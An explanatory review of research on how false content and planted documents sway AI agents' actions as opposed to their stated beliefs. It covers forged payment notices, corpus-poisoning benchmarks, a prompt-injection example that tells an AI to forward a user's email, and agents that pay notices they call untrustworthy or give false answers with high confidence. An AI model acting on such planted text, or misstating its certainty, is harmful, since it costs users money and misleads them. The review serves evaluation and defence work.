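# Measuring Belief Manipulation in AI Agents by What They Do

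## Why a correct answer can hide a harmful action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a payment form or a trading account. People ask agents to pay the week's bills, find a cheaper supplier and order from it, or file a claim before Friday. To do these tasks, an agent has to read web pages, messages and news that nobody has checked, and some of it is false. Researchers have mostly measured how easily false material sways a model by asking it questions and grading its answers. A smaller, more recent group of studies gives the model a task and tools and records what it does. The two methods can give different results for the same model and the same text.

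A model can rate a false payment notice as untrustworthy and still act on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models read a notice from an invented organisation and rate its credibility from 1 to 7. The user then asked the model to do what the notice called for, such as sending a payment, with a simulated tool. Of the payment and credential notices it had itself rated 3 or lower, Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, acted on 99%. Gemma-2-9B-IT acted on 65%, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 39%, Gemma-2-27B-IT on 34%, and Gemini-3.6-Flash, a newer commercial model, on none. A tester who checked only the ratings would have passed Qwen3-14B on every notice it rated 3 or lower. Four of the five models are small and well behind the best agents of late 2026, so these percentages don't show how those agents would behave.

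### Beliefs, actions and two kinds of planted text

A stated belief is what a model says when asked whether something is true, likely or credible. An action is a choice the model makes with its tools, such as sending a payment, submitting a form or deciding whether to place an order. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a stated belief as a response *y* to a question *x*, with probability *p*(*y* | *x*), and behaviour as an action *a* chosen from the available tool calls, with probability *p*(*a* | *x*). If the model then reads further text *c*, either can change without the other. Its stated belief has shifted if *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) differs from *p*(*y* | *x*), and its behaviour has shifted if *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*) differs from *p*(*a* | *x*).

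Neither an agent's answer nor its action is the belief itself. Geng and colleagues point out that people's words and actions can both differ from their private beliefs, for instance because they want to look good, and that language models sometimes show similar tendencies. Kanaan and colleagues likewise treat a credibility rating as something a model expresses and make no claim about an internal state behind it. An observer can still infer the belief that would explain an agent's choice, which is the belief shown in action. A belief-action gap exists when this belief conflicts with the stated one on the same matter, as when an agent calls an invoice fake but pays it.

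Misleading content leads a reader to a false conclusion without giving the agent any instructions. Examples include invented product reviews, a doctored sales chart, and a false report that two companies are about to merge. Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in what an agent reads, such as a hidden line in a web page that tells any AI system reading the page to forward its user's email. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack as one in which a third party, who is neither the user nor the AI, places malicious instructions in the conversation.

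Planted instructions and false evidence call for different defences. An agent can refuse a planted instruction without knowing whether anything else on the page is true, because it should never take orders from a web page. No comparable rule exists for false evidence. An agent asked to compare suppliers has to let the reviews influence it, and it is useless if it disregards them all. It has to work out which reviews to believe, often with nothing to check them against.

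In practice, injected orders and misleading content are harder to separate than the definitions suggest. More elaborate injections surround the order with a plausible story. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, a filter that screens incoming text then faces "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation". Google DeepMind's catalogue of attacks on agents still separates the two. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, it puts hidden instructions in one class and emotional or authoritative-sounding content that throws off an agent's reasoning in another. The payment notices above are close to the border. They ask their reader to do something, but the order to the agent comes from its own user, and whether the agent should obey depends on whether the notice is true.

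### Four combinations of answer and action

Suppose an agent receives a forged invoice, gives an opinion on it, and decides whether to pay. The forgery can mislead the agent in its opinion, its decision, both, or neither.

| | Right action | Misled action |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | The agent calls the invoice a forgery and does not pay. | The agent calls the invoice a forgery and pays it. |
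| **Misled answer** | The agent calls the invoice genuine but does not pay, because its user allows payment only against an order number and the invoice has none. | The agent calls the invoice genuine and pays it. |

A question-answering test passes both agents in the top row and fails both in the bottom row. It therefore gets the top right cell badly wrong, where the model scores full marks even though money leaves the account. It also counts a failure in the bottom left cell, where no money moves. This second error is more forgivable because an agent that vouches for a forged invoice may lead its user to pay it by hand, and a different user may not have the rule about order numbers. A test that scored only payments would miss this risk, so there is a case for recording both the answer and the action.

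Geng and colleagues give some reason to think it is not rare for a model to change its answer without changing its behaviour, or the reverse. After debating another model on moral dilemmas and safety questions, Claude-4-Sonnet changed its stated belief in 24.9% of cases and its behaviour in 40.0%. For GPT-5, also a 2025 model, the figures were 54.7% and 40.6%. If both measures cover the same set of questions, Claude-4-Sonnet changed its behaviour but not its answer in at least 15% of cases, and GPT-5 changed its answer but not its behaviour in at least 14%. A model that changes its mind on a moral dilemma has not necessarily been deceived, so these figures indicate how loosely answers and actions are linked but don't measure how much harm results.

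### How the action can flip while the answer stays the same

An agent can end up in the top right cell even when its reasoning is sound, though sometimes it may simply be incoherent.

Suppose an agent thinks a false notice is 10% likely to be genuine. It then reads misleading content, such as a second message that appears to confirm the notice, and its estimate rises to 30%. If a tester asks "Is this notice genuine?" before and after, the agent will answer "no" both times because both estimates are below 50%, so the test will show no effect from the misleading content.

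Now add stakes. Acting on a genuine notice gains 4 (the agent keeps a booking that would otherwise lapse, say), acting on a false one costs 1, and doing nothing gains and costs nothing. If *p* is the agent's probability that the notice is genuine, the expected value of acting is

4*p* − 1(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1.

The expected value of paying, 4*p* − (1 − *p*), is zero at *p* = 1/5, positive above that and negative below it. At 10% it is −0.5, so the agent does nothing. At 30% it is +0.5, so the agent pays. Because the notice is false, the misleading content has caused the agent to lose 1. More generally, with a gain *G* and a loss *L*, the agent acts when *Gp* is greater than *L*(1 − *p*), or equivalently when *p* is above *L*/(*G* + *L*).

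The agent's answer and action are consistent, just as someone can think it probably won't rain and still take an umbrella. The agent answers yes only if it thinks the claim is more than 50% likely, but it acts on the claim above 20%. The misleading content raised its estimate from 10% to 30%, which was enough to change the action but not the answer. A tester who asked for a percentage instead of a yes or no would have seen the rise, but still couldn't have told from the percentage alone whether the agent would now pay, because that depends on the stakes.

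The next table keeps the two estimates fixed and varies the stakes. In every row, the agent sees 100 false notices, and misleading content raises its estimate that each one is genuine from 10% to 30%. It still correctly answers "not genuine" all 100 times.

| Gain if genuine | Loss if false | Acting pays above | At 10% | At 30% | Loss that the misleading content adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 20% | declines | acts | 100 |
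| 1 | 4 | 80% | declines | declines | 0 |
| 19 | 1 | 5% | acts | acts | 0 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 20% | declines | acts | 100,000 |

In the second row, a mistake costs more than a success brings in, so the agent does not pay. A stronger deception that raised the agent's belief from 10% to 60% would change its answer from "no" to "yes" but still produce no payment, which is the bottom left cell of the earlier table. In the third row, the agent pays whatever it reads. It loses 100 with or without the misleading content, so a researcher who counted payments but never ran the task on clean evidence would wrongly blame the deception for all of them. The first and last rows have the same threshold and the same number of wrong payments, because only the ratio of gain to loss sets the threshold, but the harm differs by a factor of a thousand. Even a count of wrong actions can therefore understate what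 is at risk, and some studies also measure the loss itself.

Doing nothing also has a downside. If the agent's 30% estimate is accurate, 30 of every 100 such notices are genuine. With the stakes in the first row, acting on all 100 would yield a net gain of 30 × 4 − 70 × 1 = 50. An agent that refused them all would never act on a false notice, but it would forgo that gain. It therefore makes sense to test agents on genuine requests as well as false ones.

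The arithmetic assumes that the agent has something like a probability and picks the option with the higher expected value. Work on formal models of belief examines when an observer may assume this. It is not at all clear that the assumption holds for Qwen3-14B, which paid almost regardless of its own rating.

### The same difficulty in research on people

Researchers found that people's answers can differ from their actions long before there were language models. In a 1934 paper, the Stanford sociologist Richard LaPiere described two years of driving around the United States with a Chinese couple at a time of strong anti-Chinese feeling. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. Six months later, LaPiere wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race". Of the 128 that replied, 92% said no. Hotels and restaurants that the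 couple had never visited gave similar replies, so the visits do not explain the answers.

*Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) defines an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way. It argues that LaPiere found a gap between that tendency and questionnaire answers, and that many readers mistook this for a gap between attitudes and behaviour. LaPiere worried about people assuming that a written answer predicts what someone will do in a particular situation. Much the same worry applies when testers ask a model whether a notice is genuine and infer from a "no" that it won't pay.

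Answers can predict conduct when the question closely matches the behaviour. Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, described attitudes and behaviours by their target, action, context and time, and found strong relations only where at least the target and the action matched. In *Theory of planned behavior*, Ajzen (1991) gives the example of predicting whether people will give money to the Red Cross. The question should be whether they intend to give money to the Red Cross, because asking whether they intend to give money in general, or to help the Red Cross in some way, is too loose. By this standard, the targets in LaPiere's study didn't match, since he asked in his letter about a whole people and the clerk was looking at two well-dressed guests. The question "Is this notice genuine?" has the right target for predicting a payment but leaves out the action.

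Even a well-matched attitude is only one of several influences on behaviour. *The Theory of Planned Behavior* (Bosnjak, Ajzen and Schmidt, 2020) summarises Ajzen's theory, in which behaviour follows from an intention, and the intention depends on the person's attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel, and how far they think the act is within their control. A hotel clerk who dislikes the idea of Chinese guests may still find it awkward to refuse two of them to their faces. Applying the whole theory to language models would be hard to justify, but a direct request from a user is a plausible counterpart to the guest at the desk.

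Research on how misinformation affects people has mostly measured belief rather than behaviour. *What do we study when we study misinformation?*, a review of 759 studies published between 2016 and 2022, found that 78% measured whether participants believed the false material and 12 studies, under 2%, measured anything participants did. Of those 12, 11 looked at online acts such as sharing an article, and the other timed how fast people tapped keys in a laboratory. *The Psychological Impacts and Message Features of Health Misinformation* covers 64 randomised trials, none of which directly measured a health behaviour such as vaccination. The closest measures were whether people signed a petition about the environment and whether they wrote a comment.

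## What an action can reveal about a belief

An agent that pays a forged invoice may believe the invoice is genuine. Or it may suspect a forgery but judge that a missed payment would cost more, have instructions to pay anything under £50 without checking, or have pressed the wrong button. The recorded payment would be the same in every case. An action depends on the agent's beliefs, goals, instructions and competence, so no single action can establish what the agent believes. When several explanations fit the same data equally well, statisticians call it an identification problem.

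With a gain of 4 and a loss of 1, as in the earlier example, an agent that maximises expected value pays whenever its probability *p* that the invoice is genuine is above 20%. An observer who sees it pay can infer only that *p* is above 20%, and even that requires knowing the agent's goals. Suppose the agent also counts refusing its user as a loss of 1. Paying is still worth 5*p* − 1, but refusing is now worth −1 rather than 0, so the agent pays at any *p* above zero. It could be almost certain that the invoice is forged, and an observer who didn't know about the added loss would still conclude that *p* is above 20%.

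An observer can learn more by watching several choices with different stakes. For example, an agent could be offered four bets that the invoice is genuine, each losing 1 if it is not and gaining 19, 9, 4 or 2 if it is. By the same rule, the cut-offs are 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. An agent that declines only the bet with a gain of 2 is acting as if *p* lies between 20% and 33.3%. A hidden cost of refusing would still distort this estimate. A cost of 0.5 would halve every cut-off, so the same four choices would imply a *p* between 10% and 16.7%. But as long as the hidden cost stays the same, an agent that starts taking bets it used to decline must have raised its estimate of *p*. Changes in belief are therefore easier to infer than levels, which is a good reason to compare runs on clean and misleading evidence.

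An observer who may assume any goals cannot infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, no matter how many there are. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the simplest case in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. If an agent's goals can depend on the exact text it reads, an observer can explain every action without attributing any beliefs to the agent, by supposing that it wanted to take exactly that action when it read that text. Yamin and colleagues therefore let the goals depend only on the action and the true state of the world, for example on whether the agent pays and whether the invoice is genuine.

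### Beliefs as whatever best predicts behaviour

Interpretationism is the philosophical view that a system has whichever beliefs and desires best predict its actions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) takes its version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who require that the prediction be good enough and that it treat the system as rational. On this view, an agent really believes an invoice is genuine if that belief predicts what the agent does across a wide enough range of situations.

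One objection is that an observer can always find some set of beliefs and desires that fits an agent's actions. An agent that pays every forged invoice may believe the invoices are real, or it may recognise every forgery and want the forgers to have the money. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, accepts that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour, and concludes that the observer needs a standard for what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. This standard answers the objection but has a drawback. If an agent's conduct is too erratic to fit any sensible set of beliefs, an interpretationist has to say that it has no definite beliefs on the matter, rather than that it has been fooled.

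Yamin and colleagues turned this kind of standard into two tests. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The first test requires the stated probability to contain everything the model knows that is relevant to the decision. If a model gives a group of patients a 20% chance of disease, and the ones it chooses to treat turn out to be ill more often than the ones it doesn't, its decisions must draw on information that the 20% leaves out. An agent that reported and acted at random would pass this test, so the second requires that a higher stated probability shift the model's choices towards actions that are better when the disease is present. Across four medical settings, they found that models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, but only a little for the strongest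 models.

### Inferring one hidden belief from sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder treated a model's belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects imperfectly. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a transcript of the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher average result.

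Each case had 16 outputs. Three were reports of likelihood, given as a number, on a five-point verbal scale, and as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision had no stated stakes. The remaining 12 used the four cut-offs above, each expressed in three equivalent ways: as an instruction to act above that probability, as a bet, and as a statement of how much worse a miss was than a false alarm.

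Their statistical model assumes that each case has a hidden degree of belief *z* between 0 and 1. The chance that the language model says yes to decision *j* depends on *z* through

logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 | *z*) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*), with *β*ⱼ > 0.

The logit of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The ratio −*α*ⱼ/*β*ⱼ is the logit of the cut-off, the value of *z* at which the agent chooses yes half the time, and *β*ⱼ sets how sharply its choices change around that point. With a cut-off of 20% and *β* = 2, an agent acts about 16% of the time when *z* corresponds to a probability of 10%, and 75% of the time when it corresponds to 30%. With *β* = 10, the agent almost never acts at 10% and acts 99.5% of the time at 30%. The numerical probability reports scatter around *z* itself, which sets the scale of this hidden number.

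These restrictions answer much of the objection to interpretationism. Since *β* must be positive, a stronger belief can only make a yes more likely, and since a single *z* must account for all 16 outputs, the observer can't invent a new belief to explain each one.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the *α*s and *β*s on one set of cases. On fresh cases, they inferred *z* from the three likelihood reports to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions to predict the reports. The nine models tested were GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B, and Gemma 3 in its 4B, 12B and 27B sizes. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to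 90% of the variation in their outputs. Less capable models did much worse. Adding a second hidden number, or allowing a more flexible relationship between *z* and the outputs, made no detectable difference.

They also found that asking for a probability works fairly well. For the best models, one numerical report had over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. If those answers gave a concordance of 0.90, which is 0.40 above guessing, the single report would give at least 0.86. Weaker models' reports were less informative. These models also applied different cut-offs to equivalent problems, often requiring more confidence to accept a bet than to follow an instruction with the same cut-off. GPT-5.6 Terra showed little of this inconsistency.

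### Bets, games and grids where actions fall short

Several other studies find that models act against their apparent beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, gave seven models 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them the market's probability and asked them to bet. A model that thinks an event is 60% likely should bet on it at a market price of 45% and against it at 70%. No model bet on the side its stated belief favoured more than 79% of the time in any setting, and the GPT models got it wrong more often than not. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small, all old by late 2026.

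Pal and colleagues checked that the models could bet correctly by offering them bets on a fair coin at a price of 25% or 75%. All but Gemma chose the right side every time, and GPT-4o and both Gemini models also got the size of the bet exactly right. So an inability to bet correctly doesn't explain the results for the stronger models. Unstable estimates could explain some of them. A model whose estimate shifts from 47% to 44% will switch sides at a price of 45.4%, even though the estimate has barely changed. But random shifts of this kind would push the match rate towards half, not below it. A rate below half requires a more systematic cause, such as a tendency to bet on the more likely outcome whatever the price.

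The same study found problems in how models update their beliefs. Each model saw part of a patient's record and estimated the probability of diabetes, then saw the rest and estimated again. Under Bayes' theorem, the second probability should follow from the first and the model's own estimates of how likely the new evidence would be with and without the disease. The models' answers differed from the Bayesian result by roughly 24 percentage points for Llama and 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first, even though it was based on more evidence.

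In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for beliefs inside the models. In their simplest game, an agent repeatedly chooses A or B against an opponent who plays A with a fixed, undisclosed probability. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical model applied to a network's internal activity, to estimate that probability from the LLM's state just before it chose. They then calculated the best response, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff if the estimate was right. Playing the best response would have earned more than the LLM's own policy in about 95% of games for Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Llama closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play.

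In many of these games, the best action doesn't depend on what the opponent does, so this result may not show a failure to act on a belief. In one of Sobotka and colleagues' example games, the agent gets 4.2 or 4.4 points for playing A and 9.6 or 7.9 for playing B, so B is always better. They drew the payoffs at random, so about half of all games should be like this. If 95 in 100 games show a shortfall, at least 45 of those shortfalls must come from games where the same action is best under any belief about the opponent. In those games, the model has failed to use the payoffs. The researchers also found that models favoured the letter A even when B was listed first, which is hard to describe as a belief or a goal.

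In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a 9 × 9 text grid, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was and whether it had the key. Because they had no payoffs to work with, they inferred what the model valued using inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an agent's choices to the values that would make those choices sensible. They then measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the decoded belief.

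That loss averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it could reason first. The decoded belief became vaguer after reasoning, so the improvement didn't come from a sharper idea of where the model was. The size of the gap is uncertain because it depends on inferred values that predicted only 29% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45% after, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases that need no inferred values. In each, the model chose to move into a wall but correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. These cases show that this mismatch can happen, but not how often.

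### Whether these results conflict

An agent's behaviour can be predictable without being optimal. Suppose the best response is to pay whenever the probability is above 20%, but an agent pays only when it is above 50%. An observer who knows the agent's *z* can predict every payment, so the agent would score a perfect concordance, even though it would wrongly refuse to pay at 30%. Smolin and Wilder mainly measured whether one belief predicts what a model does, whereas Sobotka and colleagues and Okcu and colleagues measured whether the model takes the best action given its belief.

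The studies also differ in their models and conditions, though Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B appear in both the sixteen-answer study and the strategic games. Neither study provides evidence that models of this strength reliably act on their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before each answer, while the open-weight models in the strategic games had to reply with a single letter. Reasoning seems to help. It shrank the gap in the grid world, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could use a scratchpad, showed little of the bias towards particular letters.

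Sobotka and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mini would have gained from following its own stated belief in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. Smolin and Wilder tested only decisions with two options, so the high scores they report are good evidence that capable models behave as if they hold a belief about a simple yes-or-no matter, but weaker evidence that an agent choosing among a dozen suppliers does the same.

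### Longer tasks and misleading evidence

An agent paying bills may read forty messages before it acts, but Smolin and Wilder studied single decisions and left longer tasks to future work. The grid world takes many moves to complete, but the model saw the whole grid at each move and had no record of earlier moves, so each move was also a single decision. The repeated games are closer to a long task. In those games, Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in the decoded belief with the change Bayes' theorem required. By round 10, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value, mostly because the models reacted too little to new evidence. It also fell for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but more slowly.

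A model's beliefs also vary between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times and asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. For a given case, about half the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So if a tester asks a fresh copy of an agent what it believes, its answer may differ from the one that the copy handling the payment form would have given.

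None of these studies tested whether an agent would act on planted false evidence. Werewolf comes closest, because some players in the transcripts try to deceive the others, but this is part of the game's rules, so a reader expects it. Misleading content could affect an action in two ways. Suppose an agent normally pays only when *z* is above 20%. If a false message raises *z* from 10% to 30%, the link estimated on clean cases predicts that the agent will now pay, and the message can reasonably be said to have deceived it. If the agent pays even though its likelihood reports still put *z* at 10%, something other than the belief has changed the action, perhaps the urgency of the message or a direct request from the user. A tester can't predict from high concordance on neutral cases which of these will happen.

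### What a study must check before it says "belief"

Suppose a study finds that an agent pays more often after reading a false notice. Each row of the table gives another explanation for the payments and a way to test it.

| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The agent pays whatever it reads. | Run the same task with clean evidence, and include requests that are plainly false. |
| Its goals or instructions changed along with the evidence. | Keep the request, rules and stakes the same in both runs. |
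| It can't work out which action is better. | Give it the same choice with a known probability, as in the coin-toss bets. |
| It favours a label, a position or a form of words. | Swap the labels and the order, and put the same stakes in different ways. |
| It acts on a cost that the tester has overlooked. | Vary the stakes and see whether the cut-off moves as it should. |
| The tester chose a belief to fit the action. | Infer the belief from some outputs and predict others. |

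Asking an agent what it believes before it acts in the same run may change what it does. Yamin and colleagues note that this happens with people, and they asked for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations to avoid it. But the agent may reason differently in a separate conversation and so form a different belief. Smolin and Wilder's branching method avoids both problems. The tester copies the run just before the action, asks some copies what they believe and lets the others act. In their experiments, answers generally predicted actions better when the answering and acting copies shared the same reasoning.

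The most informative check for misleading content would be to estimate the link between belief and action on clean cases, then test whether it still predicts what the agent does on misleading ones. The check also needs a simple baseline, such as the agent's average rate of payment, because an agent that pays nearly every time is easy to predict without considering its beliefs. Paired runs alone can show that the false notice caused the extra payments, but not that the agent believed the notice.

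## Planting false documents in a search corpus and scoring the answer

Researchers most often study misleading content by adding false or misleading items to the documents an agent searches, which makes them a poisoned corpus. They ask the agent a question it has to search the corpus to answer, then compare its answer with one from a paired run without the planted items. Several studies also record the agent's actions, namely its searches and the pages it chooses to open, but the score depends on its final written answer.

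### One false article in an invented world

On the real web, a model may remember an answer from its training instead of working it out from what it reads, and nobody has labelled which pages are false. Shah and Ozgur (2026) avoided both problems in *Synthetic Web* by having GPT-5 invent four worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites. For each world, GPT-5 drew up topics, a timeline, and a set of news sites, blogs, research sites and conspiracy sites. Shah and Ozgur gave 43% of the sites a low credibility score and the rest a high one. They set publishing frequency independently of credibility, so that an agent couldn't judge a site's credibility by how often it published. GPT-5 then wrote the facts about each topic, articles reporting them from different angles, and other articles making precise but false claims, so even the clean runs contain some misleading content.

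To make sure that agents had to search, Shah and Ozgur put each question to GPT-5 four times without tools and removed those it got right at least twice. This filter leaks a little. If GPT-5 guesses an answer correctly with probability *q*, the question survives when at most one of the four guesses is right, which has probability

(1 − *q*)⁴ + 4*q*(1 − *q*)³.

A question that GPT-5 guesses right a quarter of the time has a 74% chance of staying in the set, and one it guesses right half the time has a 31% chance. Some of the 587 remaining questions may therefore be guessable, but both conditions use the same questions, so guessing can't explain a drop in accuracy between them.

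The agent had a search tool, which returned ten results with a title, snippet and site name for each, and a tool for opening articles. Shah and Ozgur told it to be sceptical and compare sources, and to finish with an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and an explanation. In the misleading runs, they put an extra article, written to contradict the true answer, at the top of the first search's results. One question was about the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the true figure of $2.5 million, but the false article gave $8.7 million and cited a review that did not exist.

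| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, one false article | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 72% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 65% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 86% |

GPT-5 lost the most points, but GPT-4o lost the largest share of its correct answers. Shah and Ozgur also tested o4-mini and o1-mini, but these models answered almost nothing correctly even in clean runs, so their results can't show the effect of the false article. All six models are from OpenAI and date from 2025 or earlier.

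The agents could make up to 100 rounds of tool calls. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 calls in clean runs and 6.61 in misleading ones, although an agent that noticed the contradiction might have been expected to search more. These averages could hide differences between runs, and the traces include failures after both short and long searches. GPT-4o answered the question about the fine after one search and one article, giving the false figure with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still wrongly answered $8.7 million. In those runs it had already found the evidence it needed, so more searching might not have helped. The models' stated confidence stayed high as their accuracy fell, so a user couldn't have spotted the bad answers by asking the agent how sure it was.

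People did far better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one world, they scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. This is good evidence that the questions can be answered, and Shah and Ozgur claim no more than that. The five-point drop probably understates the false article's effect on people, because each question came up in both conditions, and someone who had already found the true figure when the false article was absent might have remembered it.

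Shah and Ozgur report only accuracy, so we can't tell how many of the lost answers were directed failures, in which the agent gives the particular wrong answer that the planted article supports. Their grading model, Claude Opus 4.1, did mark whether each wrong answer matched a known false claim. In one run, o1 made ten calls and replied that its data were incomplete. That reply and an answer of $8.7 million both count as wrong, though a user would much rather be told that the data were incomplete.

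### Research reports that adopt a false conclusion

A deep research agent runs many searches on an open question and writes a long report, so it has more chances than a short-answer agent to catch a falsehood or lose track of where a claim came from. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 100 tasks from an existing benchmark, using false documents written by a system they call MisKnow-Agent.

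Each task starts with a blueprint containing a false conclusion, a list of invented institutions at three levels of authority, and a rule for deciding whether a report has adopted the conclusion. One task was about how to model an electric field in a chemistry simulation. Its false conclusion was that a well-known program had gained a feature that solved the problem, and that most research groups in the field now used it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, then wrote a research paper, a news article, a blog post and a social media post supporting the conclusion for each institution. With five institutions at each level, that makes 60 documents per task and 6,000 in all.

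Five models with search tools checked every document. If any of them judged its central claims real, the system rewrote the document and submitted it again, keeping only documents that all five eventually called misleading. After a further check by hand, 5,933 remained. Zhu and colleagues also checked all 100 false conclusions against official records, primary sources or peer-reviewed work, and did not accept a failed web search as proof that something didn't exist.

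The filter makes the test easier, because it removes any falsehood that a verifier failed to catch. But it also makes the results more troubling, because the three verifiers, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro, were the same models that ran the agents. Each model had called the remaining documents misleading when asked to check them, yet an agent built on that model could still use one in a report. This resembles a belief-action gap, although the verifier and the agent worked in separate conversations, and the verifier had been told to look for falsehoods.

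Zhu and colleagues' main measure is the false-conclusion adoption rate, the share of finished reports that endorse the false conclusion rather than only quoting or refuting it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro graded the reports and agreed with human graders on 99.7% of a sample of 300. The agents used two open-source frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with the three models. Without planted documents, none of the six combinations adopted a false conclusion. The average rate was 54.7% with one planted document, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five, so the first document accounted for most of the increase.

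An agent can avoid a false conclusion by recognizing that it is false or by never coming across it. Zhu and colleagues distinguished these cases by recording whether each agent had retrieved at least one planted document. Agents adopted the false conclusion only when they had retrieved one, so the adoption rate equals the share of tasks in which the agent retrieved a planted document, multiplied by the share of those tasks in which it adopted the conclusion.

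| Model | Framework | Found a false document | Adopted the conclusion, if found | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1-Pro | WebThinker | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | DeerFlow | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | WebThinker | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | DeerFlow | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | WebThinker | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | DeerFlow | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |

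With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker looks much safer than DeerFlow, mostly because it found the false documents less often. Once it had found one, it was nearly as likely as DeerFlow to adopt the document's conclusion. Anyone choosing a framework on the last column alone would overestimate WebThinker's ability to reject false documents.

Adoption also depended on the apparent source. Averaged over the six combinations, it fell from 61.0% for documents attributed to prestigious institutions to 57.7% at the middle level and 46.2% at the lowest. Zhu and colleagues instructed the writing model to keep the prose equally good at every level and change only the publisher's name and address, so the comparison isolates the effect of the publisher's identity fairly well. Research papers led to adoption in 61.0% of reports, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. The effect of document type is harder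 to isolate because posts are also much shorter and have less room for detail.

Google's commercial system Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents came from prestigious institutions and in 8% when they came from obscure ones. Zhu and colleagues couldn't alter its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files and left its web search on. These figures are hard to compare with the others because an agent might reasonably give more weight to a file from its user than to a page it found itself.

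Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow: an instruction to treat every claim as unverified until reliable sources supported it, and a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. Without either defence, adoption rates ranged from 60% to 76% across models. The instruction lowered the range to 37–57%, and the second agent lowered it to 20–58%. Using both gave rates as low as 15%, but for Intern-S1-Pro the combination (62%) did worse than either defence alone. The second agent searched the same poisoned corpus as the first, so it could find the false documents again and take them as confirmation. The adoption rate also doesn't show whether a defence makes reports omit true findings, since a report that left out every surprising finding, true or false, would score zero, the best possible result.

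### Whether the place in the search results matters

Shah and Ozgur showed that one false article at the top of the search results is enough to do great damage. They suggest, as a hypothesis, that agents trust the top result. But they compared a false article in first place with no false article at all, so they can't separate the effect of its position from the effect of its presence. To find out whether the article has to be at the top, they would need to test the same article in fifth and tenth place. They also call top placement a lower bound on how vulnerable agents are, which seems backwards, because first place is probably the worst case if rank matters at all.

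Zhu and colleagues varied rank by moving up to three false documents to the front or back of a results list, or leaving them ranked by relevance. Average adoption was 66.2% with the documents at the front, 65.5% when they were ranked by relevance and 64.5% with them at the back.

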